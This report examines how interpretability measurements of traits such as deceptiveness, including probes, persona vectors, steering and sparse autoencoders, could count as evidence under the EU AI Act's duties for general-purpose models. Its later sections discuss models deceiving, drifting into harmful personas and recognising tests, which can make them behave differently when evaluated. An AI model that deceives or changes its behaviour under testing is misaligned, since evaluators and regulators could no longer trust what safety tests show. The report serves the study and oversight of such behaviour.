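# Interpretability measurements as conformity evidence under the EU AI Act

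## What must a provider show under the AI Act, and to whom?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers the large models on which companies build such products, and its heaviest duties fall on the developers of the most capable models. Those developers must evaluate their models, look for risks of large-scale harm, reduce those risks and document the work for a regulator in Brussels.

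Developers gather evidence of conformity mostly by giving a model questions and tasks and recording what it does. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, offers another kind of evidence. Researchers can use the numbers inside a network as it runs to compute a score for a trait, such as a tendency to deceive. The usefulness of such a score to a regulator depends partly on the science and partly on what the law requires a provider to show.

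### Which models the heavier duties cover

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how the Act grew out of EU product-safety law. The European Commission proposed the Act well before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators added rules on models during the negotiations. The Act therefore regulates both AI systems and models. According to the Commission, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

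A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses computing power as a stand-in. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is about the computation needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large body of data. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even at ten times the threshold, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

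The heavier duties apply to a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale among the companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A measurement of deceptiveness would bear most directly on loss of control.

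*EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the two ways a model can enter this class under Article 51. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The second is designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data and the model's level of autonomy. A provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission without delay, and may argue that the model's specific characteristics should keep it out of the class.

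Carey criticizes this scheme for treating systemic risk as all-or-nothing. In Carey's view, the concept mostly expresses uncertainty about what these models might do and leaves providers to decide much of what the risk consists of. This affects the evidence, because a provider that helps decide which risks count also helps decide what to measure.

### The duties in Article 55 and the file behind them

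Article 55(1) contains four duties, on top of those that bind every provider of a general-purpose model. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the legal text. In short, the provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
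- (b) work out which systemic risks the model could pose across the EU and what their sources are, whether in its development, its release or its use, and reduce those risks;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
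- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Internal measurements matter mainly for points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1). Point (b) prescribes no method, and a lasting tendency to deceive users or testers would plausibly count as a source of risk under it. Point (a) is harder to meet because it requires methods that are both standardised and state of the art. In a young field, methods tend not to be both, since a technique usually becomes standard some years after it was new. Article 55 does not list acceptable protocols.

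Every provider must draw up technical documentation of its model and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The documentation must cover the training and testing process and "the results of its evaluation", and the provider must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model a different set of documents, meant to give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of these documentation duties, unless their model carries systemic risk.

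An internal measurement would therefore normally go from the provider to the AI Office and to no one else. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets.

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical file, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* shows in two sections. The first applies to all providers and covers items such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing resources, energy consumption and what the developer designed it to optimise for. The second applies only to models with systemic risk and begins with a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results. The evaluations may use available public protocols and tools or "other evaluation methodologies".

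Under Annex XI, a provider may document an evaluation even if its method is private, experimental or of the provider's own making, as most internal measurements are. The description must include the evaluation criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Annex XI governs what goes into the documentation, while Article 55(1)(a) governs how the provider must evaluate, so a home-made method can belong in the documentation and still fall short of a "standardised protocol". The safer reading is that such a method can add to an evaluation that meets Article 55(1)(a) by other means, but that a provider who relied on it alone would be taking a legal risk.

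The Commission could narrow the gap under Article 53(5), which empowers it to set measurement and calculation methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The provision singles out computing resources and energy consumption with the words "in particular", which arguably leaves room for methods of measuring other things.

### Why "conformity evidence" is a loose term

Under EU product law, certain products must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. This is a formal check that the product meets the legal requirements, and once it passes, the manufacturer may affix the CE mark seen on toys and kettles. Sometimes the manufacturer does the check itself, and in other cases it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that public authorities have designated to do it.

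Article 43 of the AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Article 43 does not apply to general-purpose AI models, with or without systemic risk. No notified body certifies language models under the Act, and no language model carries a CE mark because of it.

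The two regimes overlap in one case. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own model, the AI Office may be responsible for assessing the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Office responsibility for pre-market assessment of some of these systems where Article 43 requires a third party, and has the Commission entrust the work to notified bodies. They still assess the system rather than the underlying model.

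In this report, "conformity evidence" means any material a provider uses to try to show that it has met its duties. Chapter V does not use the term. The Act does refer to a "presumption of conformity" for general-purpose AI models, and that phrase has a definite legal effect.

### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they have met the duties in Article 55(1), and Article 53(4) gives the same three for documentation.

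A harmonised standard, which one of the European standards bodies writes at the Commission's request, has the strongest effect. If a provider complies with it, the authorities presume that the provider has met its duties unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption of conformity covers only the duties that the standard covers. If a standard covered model evaluation but not cybersecurity, a provider that followed it would still have to prove its cybersecurity in some other way.

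The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. It contains specific measures that a provider may take to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and providers may rely on it until a harmonised standard appears. In recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore has a recognised way of making its case to the AI Office, but the Office does not have to rebut a presumption that the signatory complies.

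A provider that follows neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not define "adequate". This option gives the provider the most freedom to use unusual evidence, including measurements of a model's internals, but leaves it entirely to the provider to persuade the Commission.

For now the practical choice seems to lie between the Code and alternative means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only those two.

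### What the 2026 amendment changed for these models

The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 changes fairly little for providers of general-purpose models. It does not alter Articles 51 to 55, Annex XI or Article 101, which deals with fines for these providers. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. While the proposal was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models, and this is also true of the final text.

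The amendment to Article 56(6) comes closest to addressing evidence. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a binding form of secondary legislation. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. The legislators reasoned that a code hardly needs formal approval if it carries no presumption of conformity.

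Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the formal approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this by confirming that providers can rely on codes assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), apparently in error for Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about authorised representatives. A court would probably not give these discrepancies much weight.

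Other changes have a smaller effect on model providers. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over many AI systems whose model comes from the same corporate group, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and law enforcement authorities, among others. Previously, the same provider had to have developed both the system and the model. A new Article 4a allows model providers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Article 64 now requires that the AI Office have adequate resources for enforcement, which matters because an authority with too few specialists can make only limited use of evidence that takes a specialist to read. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision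 of general-purpose models by 2030.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office has sole authority over these provisions (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a provider does not have to persuade 27 national regulators.

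According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine, and that the rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters.

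The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure the Commission must follow before it can impose a fine. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply with supporting evidence. What the provider submits must be "correct, complete and not misleading". In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, up to keeping a model off the market. If an internal measurement were disputed, technical experts for the provider and the Commission would probably argue over it mainly at the written reply stage.

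The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thinks their title, "Simple request for information", understates their importance. He infers from the letters that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their obligations under Article 55.

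Some providers already face the question of what counts as evidence, because they have had to decide what to tell the AI Office about how they evaluate their models.

### Behavioural evidence and internal measurement

Providers can offer two broad kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs and actions, such as the answers it gives, the requests it refuses and the commands it runs on a computer. To gather behavioural evidence about deceptiveness, for example, testers could put a model in a thousand situations where lying would help it reach its goal and count how often it lies.

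An internal measurement uses the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer while it processes an input. Testers could run the same thousand situations, record the activations and use a formula to convert them into a deceptiveness score. This score may disagree with the count. For example, a model might answer honestly in every situation and still score high, which could mean that the measurement detected deceptiveness the test didn't bring out, or that the formula is wrong.

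The main difference between a count of lies and an internal score is that the score is evidence of deception only if a further argument shows that this pattern of numbers goes with the trait. A count of lies records what the model did, and the doubt is whether the model would do the same outside the test.

Article 55(1)(a) requires "model evaluation" without limiting the term to outputs, so it does not exclude measurements of either a model's behaviour or its internals, although adversarial testing, the one method it names, usually tests behaviour. Annex XI makes the same demands of both. A provider that included an internal score in its documentation would have to explain how it computed the score, what value it would treat as a warning and how it had looked for cases in which the method fails.

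## How is a trait measured from a model's activations?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long, and each layer adds its output to those numbers before the next layer uses them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most trait measurements start from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call such lists "opaque to a human reader". To measure a trait such as deception, researchers therefore compare the activations from many deceptive and honest answers and look for a consistent difference.

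The difference researchers look for is usually a *direction*. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of graph paper, a list of 5,000 numbers marks a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. If deceptive answers tend to fall to one side of honest ones in that space, the direction runs from the honest group to the deceptive group. A new answer gets a high score if it is far along that direction.

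### From examples to a score

Measuring a trait starts with defining it in words and collecting examples that show it and examples that don't. A common method is to vary the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation, so that it calls for either a deceptive or an honest character. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each deceptive example with an honest "twin" that differs only in this instruction, so any difference in their scores comes from the instruction and not from the wording of the answer.

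Next, the measurer runs the model on the examples, records the activations at one layer and averages them over the tokens of each answer. Every answer is now a single list of numbers, h. The simplest way to find a direction, d, is to take the average for the deceptive answers, m₁, and subtract the average for the honest ones, m₀:

d = m₁ − m₀

The score of a new answer is the dot product of the direction and the answer's activations, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

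score = d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + …

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses this pair of formulas for both deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

Suppose a model had only two activations at the chosen layer. Honest answers average (1, 2) and deceptive ones (3, 1), so the direction is (2, −1). The average honest answer scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 and the average deceptive answer scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The measurer could put the threshold halfway, at 2.5. A new answer at (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the measurer flags it as deceptive.

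The score of 4 has no meaning on its own because it depends on the length of the direction. If the measurer doubled the direction, every score and the threshold would double too, and the same answers would be flagged. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology, divides each direction by its length to standardize the scale. In the example the length is √5, or about 2.24, so the score becomes 1.79 and the threshold 1.12. Scores for different traits are still not comparable. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that they had substantially different scales even after a similar correction. If a provider reported 1.8 for deceptiveness and 0.9 for sycophancy, this would not show that its model was twice as deceptive as it was sycophantic.

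Logistic regression is the main alternative to subtracting averages. It gives each answer a probability of being deceptive:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

A computer adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. The weights are again a direction, and p exceeds one half exactly when w · h is greater than −b, so −b is the threshold. Unlike subtracting averages, logistic regression takes into account how widely the individual answers scatter, so it can give little weight to an activation that varies a lot for unrelated reasons. But with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, it can easily fit chance patterns in those examples.

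*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use software tools, illustrates the usual precautions. The researchers replayed records of agents' work through the model GLM-4.7-Flash, took activations from layer 27 and put them on a common scale. They then trained three probes, for falsification, concealment and equivocation, with a penalty on large weights that discourages each probe from relying heavily on a few of them. Real cases of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so they had another model write deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 templates.

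Whatever the method, the measurer then has to test the probe on *held-out* examples, which were not used to fit it. The usual summary of the results is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If three held-out honest answers score 0, 1 and 3, and three deceptive ones score 2, 4 and 6, the deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A good AUROC shows that the probe ranks answers well, but the number of mistakes in use depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, this probe misses one of the three deceptive answers and wrongly flags one of the three honest ones.

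It also helps to check whether the fitted direction separates the pairs of responses better than random directions do. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does this by scoring the same pairs along 100 random directions.

### The persona vectors study

A trait is a lasting tendency of a model, so the score of one answer is not enough to measure it. The best-known attempt to measure traits from activations is *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, which covers traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Their automated method needs only a trait's name and a short description. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in detail.

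From a description of the trait, a large language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both. The researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then subtract the average for responses that suppress the trait from the average for those that exhibit it. The result is a persona vector, a difference of means like the one in the example above. They compute a vector for each layer and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most when they add it to the activations.

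To test whether the vectors predict behaviour, researchers needed a separate measure of how strongly a response shows the trait, so they used a second language model as a judge. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. The judge assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the trait expression score is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If the judge put 60 percent on 80, 20 percent on 40 and the rest on words that are not scores, the score would be (0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 40) / 0.8 = 70. Su and colleagues drop a response if less than a quarter of the probability falls on numbers.

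Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict expressed traits in two settings. In the first, they scored the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The score predicted how strongly the response would show the trait, so a developer could in principle catch a bad response before the model writes it. The second setting was fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector and how much of the trait the model then shows.

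These results are encouraging, but strong correlations are easier to get when the cases differ a lot. A prompt that tells a model to be evil and one that tells it to be kind should score far apart on almost any sensible measure. A regulator would more often need to compare two ordinary models that differ slightly.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues show how to turn scores for single answers into a score for a model. They studied models fine-tuned on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports. They asked each model 50 neutral questions with no system prompt, scored the answers on eight persona vectors and measured the shift from the original model in standard deviations. The more wrong the training answers were, the more the scores shifted, above all on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The models' behaviour also got worse. Among models trained on wrong mathematics,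 the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent with the mildest errors to over 60 percent with the worst.

Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors to screen training data. Their method scores each training example on a vector, compares it with what the original model would have produced, and flags the examples that would push the model towards the trait. According to the textbook, this catches problems that ordinary filters based on language models miss.

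*Knowingly Wrong* tests this on data that looks harmless. The researchers took 12 facts from recent news and wrote two datasets asserting a false version of each. One came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The first kind produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Text filters were nearly useless on this data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset. Persona vectors did better, since both kinds of false data scored higher than true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two kinds scored about the same, so the vectors detected the falsehood without showing which dataset would produce more misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues add that the method covers only traits someone has chosen in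 advance.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extends the use of persona vectors to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It calls a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, "steerable" if it appeared only when the vector was added, and "intractable" if the standard method didn't work. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models.

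The standard method can fail on traits that safety training suppresses, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it for safety. When the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce evil examples, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and transferred it to the original. A provider might therefore have to build a less safe version of its model to measure such traits.

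In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured something broader, namely how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for normal behaviour. Movement away from the assistant end of the resulting axis predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from that end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

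Two further studies suggest that such directions are more than a by-product of the prompts. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds that the relations among a model's trait directions closely match those among traits in people's impressions of personality, with warmth and competence as the two main dimensions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted from early versions of OLMo-3-7B still changed the behaviour of the finished model. A provider might therefore be able to reuse a direction across versions of a model, but would have to retest the threshold.

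### Steering as a causal check

A probe can separate deceptive from honest answers by detecting something that merely goes along with deception, such as a dramatic tone. To check whether a direction plays a part in producing the behaviour, researchers change the activations and see what the model does. This is *steering*, and the formula is

h → h + αd

where α sets the strength. In the two-number example, adding the whole direction to the average honest answer turns (1, 2) into (3, 1), the average deceptive answer. If the model then lies more, and lies less when the researchers subtract the direction, they have evidence that the direction affects lying.

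*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) helped establish the method by averaging over hundreds of contrasting pairs, which made the vector less noisy than in earlier work that used one pair. In the textbook's illustration of the "evil" vector, the model gives slightly less ethical advice at a strength of 0.5, suggests manipulation and harmful actions at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. A gradual change like this is better evidence than a test at one high strength, which might just break the model.

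Some probes fail the check. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41 to 89 percent of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent normally, and the readings of probes trained to detect truth shifted accordingly. If the answers depended on the directions the probes had found, removing those directions should have restored modern answers, but it reduced the effect by only 0 to 13 percent. The models mostly relied on something else to produce their answers.

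A probe that fails this test can still be a useful detector, much as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. But its readings may stop matching the trait when circumstances change.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also made two vectors that steer towards different tasks separately but towards an unrelated third task when added together. These results count against the assumption that a direction stands for one concept and that its length stands for the amount of that concept. Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, whereas a difference of means comes from ordinary examples, but Hewitt sees no reason to regard averages as more natural. The experiments show that such behaviour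 is possible, but not how often it happens with persona vectors. A measurer can reduce the doubt by steering at several strengths and looking for side effects.

The measured effect of steering also depends on which behaviour researchers test. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting a steering vector in four open models. They applied the same steering while a model answered a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risky task. The directions that changed the model's answers were largely separate from those that changed its behaviour in the task. Someone who tested a "risk-taking" vector only on questionnaires could therefore be wrong about what the model would do.

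### Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over neurons

Persona vectors and probes require someone to name the trait first. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations and produces a long list of candidate concepts, which researchers label afterwards. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations h as a list of features f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

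f = max(0, Wh + b), rebuilt h = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals while keeping most of the features at zero. There are usually many more features than activations, but only a few are active on any given token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. They can then use the feature's value as a score or use the feature to steer the model.

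Wang and colleagues used this method to find a "toxic persona" feature. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, this feature both predicts and controls the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) looks for personality features by comparing high-trait and low-trait behaviour in the same situations. It then rewords the texts and applies the same thresholds again to test whether the features respond to the trait or to particular phrases.

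Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a network's individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

Several researchers challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles"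 (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that about 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata admits that these figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

The November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and concedes that some neurons have unrelated meanings. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also wrote descriptions of neurons that distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

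Anthropic published partial support the same month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when it is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is active for the Gospels. Its activations alone look like an arbitrary mixture. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

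The main reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, nobody can read 286,000 of them for every token without automated help.

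Cammarata and Anthropic's researchers have made a good case that neurons are more readable than most of the field thought, but this does not mean that any single neuron measures deceptiveness. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. A probe still looks like the better tool for scoring an already named trait. One advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model itself, so an inspector would not have to check a second network.

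### What the measurer has to choose

Two competent teams could measure "deceptiveness" in the same model and get different results, because the method leaves at least eight things open.

- Definition: *AgentDecept* has separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, where another team might train one probe for deception in general.
- Examples: these can be real records, role play or invented dialogues. It may matter less which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) tried several and still got strong steering results with small open ones.
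- Labels: a measurer can label an answer by the instruction behind it or by what it contains. An honest answer from a model told to lie would count as deceptive under the first rule. Lu and colleagues had a judge discard responses in which the model had not taken on the role.
- Layer: when Long and colleagues trained probes on models told to answer falsely, accuracy peaked around layer 14 in one model and layer 21 in another, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes. Lu and colleagues mostly used the middle layer.
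- Token position: Chen and colleagues average over the response to build their vectors, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses the final token, and *AgentDecept* takes the highest score of any token. If four tokens score 0, 1, 0 and 7, the average is 2 and the highest is 7. With a threshold of 2.5, the second rule flags the answer and the first does not.
- Fitting method: difference of means and logistic regression give different directions, and the choice of scale changes the numbers again.
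- Threshold: the midpoint is only a convention. In the held-out example above, moving it from 2.5 to 3.5 would clear the wrongly flagged honest answer and catch the same two lies. Zeng and colleagues moved their own cut-offs up and down to see whether the labels changed.
- Test data: *Confidently Deceptive* warns about one dataset in which the deceptive label coincides almost exactly with the condition that produced the text. A probe could score well on it by recognising the condition.

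A team that tries five layers, four rules for handling tokens and two fitting methods has 40 versions of the same score, and a few will probably look good on the test data by luck. The usual safeguard is to make these choices on one set of examples and report results on a separate, unused set. If a provider put only the best of the 40 in its technical documentation, the AI Office could not tell how much of the result was due to selection.

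## Why measure a model's internals when its behaviour can be tested?

Testing behaviour is the obvious way to learn whether a model is dangerous, and it works well for many risks. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester can ask it. The answer is plain text, and someone else can repeat the test. Internal measurements leave far more choices to the measurer, so they are worth making only if they reveal something that a well-designed behavioural test can't.

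### What behavioural tests do well

EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index is a good example of what testers can learn from outputs alone. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the index, which is built around the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The September 2026 version has 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and covers 18 models.

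The researchers put each item to a model in several forms. They start with the published wording, but use it only for comparison, because the model may have seen it in training. They then reword the request, change its framing or level of formality, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another model writes a setting around the request, with a system prompt, background documents and earlier conversation. The researchers use fixed rules or two AI judges to grade the answers out of 100, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

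Testing each item in several forms reveals differences between models that an average hides. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B average 72.35 and 72.42. When only the lowest score on each item counts, Gemma drops to 50.28 and Llama to 35.83, so the right phrasing gets much more harmful behaviour out of Llama than out of Gemma. Across the 18 models, the drop ranges from 14 to 37 points.

Emmerson and colleagues could also check their own method. The AI judges agreed with human graders nearly as closely as the human graders agreed with each other. A human rater found that 83 percent of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67 percent did for manipulation. The code and data are public, and rerunning the tests doesn't require access to a model's activations.

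The index is weaker on loss of control, the risk that matters most for deceptiveness. Only 550 of the 12,039 responses that both AI judges graded concerned this risk, and the human graders checked five of those 550. Emmerson and colleagues say that the dashboard does not certify a model as safe or compliant.

Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 84.99 on the reworded requests to 90.70 in the written settings, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 68.97 to 51.52. Claude may behave better when a request comes with realistic context, or it may have recognised the settings as tests. These two explanations can't be told apart from the scores alone.

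### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early signs of it in two Anthropic models. Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information retrieval task, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often worked out the precise purpose of tests for unwanted behaviour.

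Testers can measure this ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, they found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, where guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* also shows that the results depend on how the tester words the questions for each model and on which model produced the transcript, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

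These measurements show what a model can do when asked. A regulator would care more about whether the model considers the question unprompted. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on evaluation awareness, and Fortune (2025) reports that the model voiced suspicions that it was being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, mostly in unusual scenarios. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but concluded that its scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic.

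Models' awareness of being tested looks difficult to remove in training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes a small training run in which researchers first filtered out every example that mentioned a test. The model still mentioned tests more often as training went on. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that larger models are better at detecting tests, and that this ability follows a power law.

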